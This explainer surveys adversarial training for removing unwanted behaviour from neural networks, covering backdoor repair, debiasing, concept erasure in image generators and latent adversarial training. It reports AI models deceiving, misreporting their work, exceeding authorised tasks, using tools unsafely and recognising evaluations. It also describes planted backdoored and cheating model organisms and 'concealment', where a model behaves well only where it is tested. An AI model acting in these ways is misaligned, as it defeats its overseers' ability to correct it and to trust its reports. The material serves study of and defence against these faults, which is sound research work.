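# Adversarial training as a way to remove unwanted behaviour from trained neural networks

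## What it means to remove a behaviour from a trained model

In adversarial training, a procedure called the adversary searches for conditions that make a neural network fail, and further training adjusts the network to behave well under those conditions. Computer scientists developed the method between 2013 and 2017 to make image classifiers harder to fool. Researchers have since also used it to remove unwanted behaviour that a network has already learned, such as a bias, a dangerous skill, a habit of cheating, or a response to a secret trigger.

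The second use exists because developers tend to find faults late. A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents (pretraining), and the developer then shapes how it answers and acts (post-training). Many faults show only in tests of the finished model, after most of the money has been spent. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the company used more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that run such models) to train its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. Few developers would repeat training on that scale to correct one fault, and the new model might still have it.

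In September 2026, internal tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, in some tests failing to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks its users had authorised without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools where that was unsafe. A developer who has a capable model with faults like these can either discard it or keep its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which store everything the network has learned) and train it further until the unwanted behaviour stops. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra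 AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not report which course the company took.

Whether further training can do the job, and what "stop" should mean, depends first on how the training works.

### The adversary's search

Ordinary training picks weights that make the loss small on a set of examples. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the right answer. Adversarial training picks weights that make the loss small on the worst nearby version of each example. In the form that Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, take over from earlier work on images, the objective is:

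min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) ]

Here θ is the weights, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct label, f the network and L the loss. The adversary adds the perturbation δᵢ to the input, and ε is its maximum size. In the inner part of the formula, the weights are fixed and the adversary searches for the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss. In the outer part, training changes the weights to reduce that loss. The old perturbation may then no longer be the worst one, so the adversary searches again.

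Without the cap, the adversary could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and it would make no sense to require the network to still answer "cat". The cap also means that the objective constrains the network only within a definite neighbourhood around each training example.

The usual method for the inner search is projected gradient descent, which, despite its name, increases the loss here. It starts from the original input, or a random point close to it, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. It takes a short step in that direction. If the new point is past the cap, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted point, and this move is the projection. It then computes a new gradient and repeats, typically for a few to a few dozen steps. Training then uses the result as an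 example with its original, correct label.

Adversarial training grew out of a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a good classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a fast one-step method for producing such images and trained networks on them. In 2017, Madry and colleagues formulated this training as a min-max problem and used projected gradient descent to generate the images, and their version became the standard one.

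A classifier small enough to compute by hand shows what the two halves of the objective do. Suppose it takes two numbers, multiplies them by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results, and answers "+1" when the total is positive. The input (1, 0.5), whose correct label is +1, scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is well above zero, so the classifier labels it correctly.

Now suppose an adversary can change each coordinate by up to a cap of 0.4. To lower the score, it decreases the first number, whose weight is positive, and increases the second, whose weight is negative. The input becomes (0.6, 0.9) and the score falls to 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the classifier is still correct. The largest possible drop in score is the cap times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which gives the same result, 1.5 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.3. With a cap of 0.6, the worst input is (0.4, 1.1), the score is 1.5 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.3,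 and the classifier is wrong. The worst-case score reaches zero at a cap of 0.5, which is the original score divided by the same sum, 1.5 / 3.

Projected gradient descent finds these points without the shortcut. With steps of 0.1 and a cap of 0.4, it reaches (0.6, 0.9) after four steps, and the projection cancels every later step.

To withstand the larger cap, training has to raise the ratio of the score to the summed size of the weights. It can do this by changing the weights relative to one another, but not by scaling them all up, since doubling every weight doubles both the score and the amount the adversary can take off it. On this example, the weight of −1 lowers the score by 0.5 and gives the adversary a second input it can change to lower the score further.

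With the usual losses, one training step on an example labelled +1 adds some multiple of the input to the weights. If the multiple is one half, a step on the adversary's input (0.4, 1.1) changes the weights to (2.2, −0.45). The score on the original input is then 1.975, and the worst score at a cap of 0.6 is 0.385. An ordinary step with the same multiple, on the unperturbed input (1, 0.5), gives weights of (2.5, −0.75), a higher ordinary score of 2.125 and a lower worst score of 0.175. Both steps make the worst score positive for this example, but the adversarial step changes the second weight, which made the classifier fragile, by 0.55 instead of 0.25, and raises the ordinary score less.

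Giving up the second coordinate makes the network worse on other inputs for which that coordinate was useful, and real networks often have such inputs. Casper and colleagues note that adversarial training typically lowers the accuracy of vision models on unaltered images, enough that developers may choose not to use it even where it helps.

In a linear classifier, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so the search always finds the worst input. A deep network's loss can have many peaks, and the search may stop at one that isn't the highest. Withstanding the search therefore doesn't show that a network would withstand every perturbation within the cap. Ziegler and colleagues (2022), cited by Casper and colleagues, also found that adversarially trained text classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable to the attack method used in training.

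The other complication is that words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so the adversary cannot follow a gradient through the text itself. Researchers get round this by letting the adversary try out whole words and phrases, or adjust the lists of numbers into which the model converts each word. It can also alter the model's internal activations, or supply the opening of a bad answer for the model to continue. The objective has the same form in all these versions, but δ is applied in a different place.

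### Planted faults and the rival methods

To test whether a repair works, researchers need a model whose fault they know exactly. They can deliberately train a model to have a particular fault. Such a model is called a model organism, a term from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose.

One common planted fault is the backdoor, also called a trojan, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a classifier might label photographs correctly unless there is a small coloured patch in the corner, in which case it gives a label the attacker chose. Backdoors are useful for studying repair because ordinary testing misses them unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

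He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, built two model organisms, only one of which had a trigger for its bad behaviour. For that one, they took 2,000 multiple-choice questions and put a cue in front of 80 per cent of them, such as a remark that a senior researcher at MIT had given the answer as (E), where (E) was wrong. They trained the model to follow the cue, and it then cheated when a cue was present and answered normally otherwise. They trained the other model only on computer code with security flaws, and it went on to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medications to a user who mentioned being bored. Someone trying to repair the first model can write examples that contain the cue if they know it, but the second model's bad behaviour is so diffuse that they can offer only general examples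 of good behaviour.

Adversarial training competes with several plainer ways of changing a finished model, and the cheating organism makes a convenient illustration of them.

*Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)* continues training on examples of the desired answers, raising the probability of each answer word by word. For the cheating model, He and colleagues used 1,000 new questions that still contained a misleading cue, each paired with honest reasoning and the correct answer.

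*Direct preference optimisation (DPO)*, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It measures how much more probable each answer has become relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, and trains the model to make this gain larger for the better answer than for the worse one. Unlike SFT, which only shows the model what to do, DPO also shows it what to avoid.

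*Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)* is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. The model answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO adjusts each answer's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's spread. He and colleagues drew four answers per question and gave +1 for the true option and −1 for the planted one. If one answer in four is right, the average is −0.5, and the right answer gets an adjusted score of about +1.7, against −0.6 for each of the others. If all four are wrong in the same way, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO can therefore fail to remove a deeply ingrained fault, because the model produces too few right answers to learn from.

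Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose a body of knowledge or the effect of some of its training data. *Gradient-ascent unlearning* tries to do this by raising the loss on examples of the unwanted behaviour, in this case cheating, while ordinary training on questions without a cue is supposed to preserve the model's other behaviour. However, the loss can rise without limit, and the procedure doesn't specify what the model should do instead of cheating.

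SFT, DPO and GRPO are only partly alternatives to adversarial training. They are ways of updating the weights once the examples have been chosen, while an adversary is a way of choosing the examples. Any of the three can use ordinary data or examples found by an adversary, so when a study reports that adversarial training beat fine-tuning, the improvement may have come from the adversary or from a change of update rule.

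### Suppression, removal and concealment

Suppose that after some such training the cheating model no longer cheats. At least three different things may have happened inside it.

The first possibility is suppression, where the behaviour no longer appears in ordinary use, though what produced it may remain in the model. There is good reason to expect this from light training, because fine-tuning acts on outputs and changes the model's internal workings only indirectly. Jain and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, likened its effect to a "wrapper" around a stable set of underlying abilities. Other work cited by Casper and colleagues found that as few as ten further training examples can bring back behaviour that a developer thought was gone.

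Removal also requires that whatever produced the behaviour is gone, so that bringing the behaviour back takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. This can be measured. If a fresh model needs 2,000 examples to learn to cheat and the repaired one needs 50, the repair left most of the underlying mechanism in place. If both need about 2,000, there is little reason to think that any of it remains. The definition relies on retraining because nobody can yet completely read a network's contents.

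In concealment, the behaviour stops where the developer tests for it and continues elsewhere. A developer might mistake suppression for removal and discover the error later, but concealment does more damage because the training also makes the developer's tests unable to reveal that it failed. Concealment requires no intention on the model's part. If training penalises cheating only on questions that look like test questions, a model that avoids cheating only on those questions satisfies the training objective as fully as a model that never cheats.

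This worry applies to the most capable systems. In OpenAI's own tests, quoted at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. thezvi concludes that similar scores may mean alignment has worsened. This inference is reasonable but not necessary, because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in the two, and good test scores alone cannot show whether it does. The findings also do not show that any repair caused the awareness.

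### How to test a repair

He and colleagues judge a repair by its immediate effect on the behaviour, its durability under further training, and how much of the model's general ability it preserves. Their results for the cheating version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, show why the immediate effect is a poor guide by itself. The exploit rate below is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without a cue but answers with the planted wrong option when the cue appears.

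| Model | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| After training to cheat | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Repaired with SFT | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| Repaired with gradient ascent | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Repaired with GRPO | 25.1% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| Repaired with SFT, then GRPO | 40.8% | 41.6% | 1.3% |

Gradient ascent achieves the lowest exploit rate, but it damages the model so badly that the model almost never answers a cued question correctly. The exploit rate counts only switches to the planted option, so it doesn't register other wrong answers or unusable ones. On a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same recipe preserved accuracy without a cue, at 56.8 per cent, but the exploit rate was still 44.7 per cent.

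GRPO alone didn't reduce the small model's cheating and made it much worse at answering the questions, while GRPO after a short round of SFT nearly ended the cheating. This fits the arithmetic above, in which GRPO has nothing to reward if a model always cheats. The original model (top row), which had not been trained to cheat, already followed the cue on about a fifth of the questions it could otherwise answer. SFT took the rate well below that, so restoring the original model and stopping the cheating are different goals even in this simple experiment.

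Ordinary safety evaluations don't test whether a repair lasts. He and colleagues test this in two ways. First, they retrain the repaired model on the data that taught it to cheat. Second, they train it on 6,000 harmless examples of step-by-step reasoning, as a customer might to improve its problem-solving, and check periodically whether the cheating has returned. The harmless training shows whether the repair will survive normal use. Retraining on the original data is a harsher test, and it also gives evidence about whether the behaviour was removed, if someone compares how quickly it returns with how quickly an untouched model learns it. In their experiments, further training often brought a behaviour back easily after SFT, even where the first measurements looked good.

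The test of whether a model keeps its useful abilities may be the one that decides what developers do. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, and according to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that would not take unsafe or unauthorised steps. Persistence and overstepping are closely related. A model that stops at every obstacle will never exceed its authority, but it will not finish much work either, so training against overstepping can easily make a model less persistent.

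Researchers disagree about which methods, if any, pass all three tests. Some think adversarial training removes the behaviour if the adversary is strong enough to reach the states from which the behaviour starts. Others think that ordinary fine-tuning on well-chosen examples, or a direct edit to the responsible weights, works as well with less effort. A third group argues that adversarial training teaches concealment, because a model trained against the tests learns to distinguish them from other inputs. Still others think that every repair of a finished model is temporary, and that the only lasting remedy is to keep the behaviour out during pretraining, for example by filtering the training documents.

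## Adversarial objectives against bias, backdoors and image concepts

The view that a strong enough adversary can remove a learned behaviour draws support from work that has nothing to do with chatbots. Since 2014, researchers have used adversaries on income predictors that treated men and women differently, on image classifiers with planted backdoors, and on image generators that produced nudity or copied a painter's style. The objectives differ in detail but roughly follow one pattern:

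min over θ of [ K(θ) + λ · max over a in A of B(θ, a) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, K is the loss on its ordinary task, and B measures how strongly the unwanted behaviour appears under condition a, which the adversary chooses from the set A. λ sets the weight of the second term. In adversarial training of ordinary image classifiers, A contains small changes to an image, and a single loss serves as both K and B.

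### Hiding an attribute from a second network

A classifier can still rely on a person's sex after it is deleted from the inputs, because occupation, marital status and choice of words carry much of the same information. Work in this area checks for that information with an adversary, a second network that learns to predict the attribute from what the classifier computes. Training then changes the classifier so that the prediction fails.

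The standard way of doing this came from a different problem. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted to train a classifier on labelled synthetic images and use it on unlabelled real photographs. They divided the network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its representation), and a label predictor, which predicts the class from that list. They then added another classifier, which learned to predict from the same list whether the image was synthetic or real. If it cannot, the two kinds of image have similar representations, and what the label predictor learned on synthetic images should carry over to real ones. The same arrangement becomes a method against bias if the added classifier has to predict "man or woman" instead of "synthetic or real".

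The adversary's weights minimise its own loss, L_adv. The encoder's weights minimise L_task − λ L_adv, which is low when the class is easy to read from the representation and the attribute is hard to read. Standard training software moves all the weights down one shared loss, so Ganin and Lempitsky put a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. One training step then goes as follows:

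1. The encoder computes the representation. The label predictor receives it directly, and the adversary receives it through the reversal layer, which passes it on unchanged.
2. The software computes both losses and sends their gradients backwards. The label predictor's weights and the adversary's weights each move to lower their own loss.
3. When the adversary's gradient reaches the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by −λ. The encoder receives the task's gradient plus this reversed one, and its weights move accordingly.

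Suppose that for one encoder weight the gradient of the task's loss is 0.3 and the gradient of the adversary's loss is 0.5, with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1. Without the reversal, the weight would change by −0.1 × (0.3 + 0.5) = −0.08, which makes the attribute easier for the adversary to predict. With the reversal, the weight changes by −0.1 × (0.3 − 0.5) = +0.02. This raises the adversary's loss by about 0.01 and the task's loss by about 0.006, because for this weight, raising the adversary's loss conflicts with lowering the task's loss.

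Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, moved the adversary to the end of the network, where it receives the prediction instead of the representation. The kind of fairness that results depends on whether the adversary also receives the correct answer. If it doesn't, training pushes towards demographic parity, meaning that predictions are statistically independent of sex. If it does, the prediction helps the adversary only when it adds information about sex that the correct answer doesn't provide, so training pushes towards equality of odds, where men and women with the same true outcome get each prediction equally often.

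Zhang and colleagues also corrected a weakness in the plain subtraction. Write g for the gradient of the task loss and h for the gradient of the adversary's loss. Gradient reversal steps against g − αh, where α plays the part of λ. If g is large and points partly along h, this step can still help the adversary. Their rule steps against

g − proj_h g − αh

where proj_h g is the part of g that lies along h. Take g = (3, 1), h = (2, 0) and α = 0.1. The plain rule moves the weights along (−2.8, −1), and the adversary's loss falls by 5.6 per unit of step size. With the projection, the weights move along (0.2, −1), so the adversary's loss rises by 0.4 while the task loss falls by 0.4.

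They tried this on census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute and equality of odds as the goal. Accuracy fell only from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent, and the error rates of the two sexes nearly met:

| Error | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts high income wrongly | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
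| Misses a high income | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, the error rates became more equal mostly because the lower ones rose. The model now wrongly predicts a high income for more low-earning women and a low income for more high-earning men.

A toy problem in the same paper shows how adversarial training changes a classifier's computation. The classifier receives r, a protected attribute that is 0 or 1, and u, a noisy measurement that tends to be higher when r is 1. Ordinary training produces the score 0.7u + 0.7r. Training against an adversary produces 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The second classifier still depends on r almost as heavily, but the weight on r is now negative and cancels r's influence on u, so the output no longer reveals r.

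The method's predictions provably satisfy demographic parity if the best possible adversary does no better than guessing the attribute Z from its overall frequencies. The lowest loss any adversary can reach is H(Z|Ŷ), the uncertainty about Z that remains after seeing the prediction Ŷ. If Ŷ carried any information about Z, this loss would be lower than H(Z), the uncertainty without seeing Ŷ, and the best adversary would do better than guessing.

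In practice, adversaries are weaker than the best possible one, and training may not converge. Zhang and colleagues call the procedure "touchy" because badly chosen settings make it diverge quickly. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that a newly trained classifier could still predict the attribute after the adversary used in training did no better than chance. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, described existing methods as only partly effective and often unstable. They trained several adversaries together and pushed them to rely on different features of the representation, which reduced bias further and made training more stable.

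Ganin and Lempitsky, like Zhang and colleagues, trained their networks with the adversary from the start. Their results are evidence that the objective can work, but only indirect evidence that it can repair a finished model. The work on backdoors starts from a finished model.

### Searching for a trigger nobody knows

Someone who downloads an image classifier may suspect a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the label that the attacker chose. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, use an adversary to find the trigger. The defender has the classifier and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, and solves

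min over θ of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ) ]

This is nearly the formula for ordinary adversarial training, but δ has no subscript. The adversary has to find a single pattern that causes errors across all the images, as a backdoor trigger does, instead of a new perturbation for each one. The search maximises the loss on the correct label, since the defender doesn't know which wrong label to aim for. The outer step then updates all the classifier's weights.

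Simply alternating the two steps worked badly: over 20 runs, the attack's success rate fell slowly and erratically. The usual recipe treats the adversary's pattern as fixed while it updates the weights, which makes sense if the search has found the true maximum, and searches for a shared pattern rarely do. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a correction. Write H(δ, θ) for the average loss and δ(θ) for the pattern that the search returns when the weights are θ. By the chain rule, the gradient of H(δ(θ), θ) with respect to the weights is

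∇_θ H + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∇_δ H

The usual method keeps only ∇_θ H and drops the term that accounts for how the adversary's pattern would shift if the weights changed. That term is zero at an exact peak, where ∇_δ H is zero, so it matters only when the search stops before reaching one.

Computing dδ/dθ directly would mean differentiating through every step of the search. The implicit function theorem instead gives this derivative from the curvature of the loss at the pattern the search finds, as −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ H, and an iterative solver approximates the result. This is the "implicit hypergradient" of the title. The theorem applies only at a stationary point, so elsewhere the formula is an approximation. Zeng and colleagues defend using it by arguing that optimisation methods of this type still work when the curvature is inexact.

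They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, after poisoning a fifth of the training images. Using 5,000 clean images, the method cut the success rate of a white-square trigger from 98.3 to 12.3 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 84.9 to 83.4 per cent. Random guessing would hit the target label about 10 per cent of the time. Across seven triggers with one target label each, final success rates ranged from 3.4 to 18.3 per cent.

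The method reduced clean accuracy more in harder conditions. With only 100 clean images, it still cut a watermark trigger's attack success from almost 100 to 4 per cent, but clean accuracy dropped from 84.9 to 76.9 per cent. When a network contained seven triggers, each for a different label, average attack success fell from 98.4 to 13.0 per cent and clean accuracy from 86.0 to 77.4 per cent.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) has the adversary act inside the network, as later methods for language models do by perturbing activations. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias. The adversary rescales each neuron's weights and bias, by up to 40 per cent in the main experiments, to raise the loss on clean images. This caused more errors in backdoored networks than in a clean one. The backdoored networks assigned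 most of the images they misclassified to the attacker's target label, although no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that the neurons behind the backdoor barely activate on clean images, but rescaling can activate them without the trigger.

This gives a way to locate those neurons. Each neuron gets a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and training adjusts only the masks:

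min over m of [ α L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) max over |δ|, |ξ| ≤ ε of L( (m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b ) ]

Here w and b are the original weights and biases, δ and ξ are the adversary's rescalings, and α balances clean accuracy against resistance to the adversary. A neuron tends to end with a low mask if rescaling it does a lot of damage. The procedure then zeroes the weights of every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the rest unchanged. The network in the main tests has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, which helps explain why 500 clean images were enough. The figures below are averages over six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10.

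| Repair | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 90.5% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning, larger steps | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 92.5% | 1.2% |

Plain fine-tuning with larger steps stopped the backdoor nearly as well. The adversary mainly made the removal more precise, which left clean accuracy more than five points higher.

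Wu and Wang also found that strengthening the adversary with a longer search can make the repair worse. They tested a trigger that blends a pattern into the whole image. With the rescaling capped at 0.1, going from one search step to ten cut attack success from 65.2 to 0.9 per cent. With a looser cap of 0.4, the same change raised it from 0.5 to 31.3 per cent, because so many neurons looked suspicious that the method could no longer pick out the ones that carried the backdoor.

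Both papers judge a repair by attack success and clean accuracy, which cannot distinguish a removed backdoor from a dormant one. Image generators provide better evidence of that difference, because researchers have attacked the repaired models in several ways.

### Erasing a concept from an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, estimating at each step how much of the current image is noise. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer these estimates. Concept erasure is further training to stop the model from producing something specific, such as nudity or Van Gogh's style.

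Gandikota and colleagues introduced a widely used method, ESD, in 2023. Let ε₀(x|c) be the original model's noise estimate for a noisy image x and prompt c, and ε₀(x|∅) its estimate with an empty prompt. For the unwanted concept c_e, ESD trains the new model to output

ε₀(x|∅) − η [ ε₀(x|c_e) − ε₀(x|∅) ]

The bracketed term is the shift in the estimate caused by the concept's name. The minus sign moves the new model's estimate in the opposite direction, and η sets how far. This changes the model's response to the name, but other wordings may still produce the concept. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack using small changes to the prompt succeeded against an ESD model 73 per cent of the time.

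AdvUnlearn includes the attack in training. The adversary searches for a prompt that makes the current model behave as the original did when given the concept's name. The prompt can differ from that name by only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training then applies the ESD target to that prompt, and the adversary searches again.

In its simplest form, this cut the attack success rate from 73 to 43 per cent but made ordinary images worse. FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, was 16.7 for the original model, 18.2 after ESD and 26.5 with the adversary (lower is better). To limit the damage, AdvUnlearn adds a term that keeps the model's noise estimates for a set of ordinary prompts close to the original ones. It also trains the text encoder instead of the U-Net, the network that estimates the noise. The retrained text encoder works in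 other diffusion models without further training.

Comparisons from 2026 confirm that AdvUnlearn resists prompt attacks, but it no longer has the best combination of robustness and image quality. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) lists the following results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, but their test conditions evidently differed, since ESD does better here than in their tests.

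| Model | Nudity without attack | With UnlearnDiffAtk | With Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.7% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 14.1 |
| ESD | 3.2% | 43.2% | 35.8% | 14.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 15.8 |
| UnHype | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 13.5 |

Without using an adversary, UnHype adds a small network that takes the prompt's embedding (the numbers that represent its meaning) as input and generates weight changes for that prompt. For a forbidden concept, these changes steer the image towards something neutral, and for other prompts they are close to zero. The original weights don't change, so anyone who can detach the small network can recover the unrepaired model. By the definitions used here, UnHype suppresses concepts by design, yet it matches AdvUnlearn on both attacks, so resistance to hostile prompts is weak evidence that a concept is gone.

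Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which AdvUnlearn had erased Van Gogh's style. The style appeared in none of the images from standard prompts, and in at most 2 per cent under five attacks that search for alternative prompts. CCE, an attack that learns a new input vector to represent the style, recovered it in 44 per cent of cases. TINA+, which uses no text and works backwards from an image towards the noise that would generate it, recovered it in 68 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the untouched model.

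That result is close to what one would expect from AdvUnlearn's design. If training changes only the text encoder, the image generator is unchanged, so the style should be largely intact when tested without text.

Xiang and colleagues' own method trains the part of the model that generates the image, again without an adversary. They made ten realistic versions of each of 100 pictures in Van Gogh's style, keeping the content the same. Then they added noise to the originals and trained the model to turn them into the edited versions. To do this, the model has to predict the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures, so it learns to treat the style as noise to remove. They trained it both with the prompt and with an empty prompt. All seven attacks then failed every time, and the model's FID was 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the original model.

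The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the group that developed the method also devised TINA+, and the method trains directly on the text-free generation that TINA+ tests. A model that could redraw almost any picture from suitable noise would also do badly on such a test, even if it stored nothing specific to Van Gogh. CCE avoids both objections because it comes from other researchers and works through the text input, and it still recovered the style from AdvUnlearn nearly half the time.

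Researchers are still working on adversarial erasure, but its old drawbacks remain. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that existing methods of this kind cannot combine high robustness with low compute use, because finding good adversarial inputs takes many samples. *TEA* (2026) says that erasure by further training, with or without an adversary, often takes a lot of compute and can degrade unrelated images. *AEGIS* (2026) proposes another adversarial method but still describes robust erasure without loss of other abilities as an unsolved problem.

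### What the developer has to know beforehand

Adversarial debiasing, the two backdoor repairs and AdvUnlearn all search for conditions that bring out the unwanted behaviour and update the network so that those conditions no longer do so. They all also use some ordinary data to protect the network's other abilities. The search covers only the set A that the developer defines, and the developer must know something about the fault to define it.

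Debiasing requires training examples labelled with the protected attribute, so it cannot target a bias that nobody has thought to label. Concept erasure starts from the concept's name, and AdvUnlearn's adversary searches only prompts near that name, which is why the model could still generate the concept without a text prompt.

The backdoor methods need the least information and data. They require neither the trigger nor the target label, and a few hundred clean images may be enough. But they rely on assumptions about the form of the fault. Zeng and colleagues look for one bounded pattern that works across images, and Wu and Wang look for neurons that are unusually sensitive to rescaling. The language model that He and colleagues trained on insecure code has no single trigger for an adversary to search for, and no single word names its fault.

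## Latent adversarial training: attacking a model's internal states

In a language model, a backdoor's trigger can be any string of words at any point in the prompt. Several groups have studied a set of backdoored models derived from Meta's open model Llama 2, and some of these models have triggers eight tokens long. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10³⁶ possible eight-token triggers, and a defender wouldn't know the trigger's length.

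A search that follows gradients needn't try every possible trigger, but it works badly unless it covers the right part of the prompt. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed this in *BEEAR*, using versions of Llama 2 with a twelve-token trigger. They searched for a single suffix that would make the model comply with many different harmful requests, then trained the model to refuse when the suffix was present. One model had its trigger at the end of the prompt and complied with 83 per cent of harmful requests that contained it. Training against a twelve-token suffix cut this to 3 per cent, after nearly 23 hours of computing. A three-token suffix cut it only to 55 per cent. Another model had its trigger at the start of the prompt, which the search didn't cover, and compliance fell only from 77 to 72 per cent.

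Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes a model's internal activations directly, without searching for the words that trigger bad behaviour. A trigger can affect the answer only by changing these activations, which are lists of numbers that an adversary can adjust by following a gradient. If training makes the model behave well in every internal state near those that ordinary prompts produce, it should also behave well on any trigger that leads to one of those states, whatever its wording.

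The idea is older than its use on chatbots. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of image classifiers in 2018, and the safety researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn wrote about versions of it between 2019 and 2022.

### Does the trigger's state lie within reach?

Many internal states correspond to no possible input, so a latent adversary can attack the model in ways that no user could. Casper and colleagues see this as the method's main advantage. The wider range of attacks is meant to cover failures that the developer didn't foresee, even though nobody expects a real attacker to edit a deployed model's activations. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024) compares this to construction, where engineers may design a building to bear five times the greatest load they expect.

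The analogy is imperfect because an engineer knows which way the load will press. A latent adversary helps against a backdoor only if the state the trigger would produce lies within the perturbation limit, or close enough for the training to carry over.

Zeng and colleagues recorded the activations of backdoored models from six attack settings at the ninth of 32 layers, for prompts with and without the trigger. In each setting, adding the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction, whatever the prompt. This suggests that applying the same shift to the activations for any prompt could stand in for the trigger. However, the evidence is a set of two-dimensional projections, which keep only the directions of greatest variation, so it doesn't show that the shift reproduces everything the trigger does.

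### Untargeted and targeted adversaries

To write the objective, split the network into two parts. The feature extractor f turns an input into activations at some hidden layer, and the remainder g turns those activations into an output. Casper and colleagues train with

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ) ]

Latent adversarial training differs from ordinary adversarial training only in where it applies δ. θ includes the weights of both parts of the model. This adversary is untargeted, meaning that it pushes the model away from the correct output yᵢ but not toward any particular alternative.

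Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the adversary a specific bad output ỹᵢ to aim for. It looks for

δᵢ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises L( g( f(xᵢ) + δ ), ỹᵢ )

and training then adjusts the weights to

min over θ of Σᵢ L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ* ), yᵢ )

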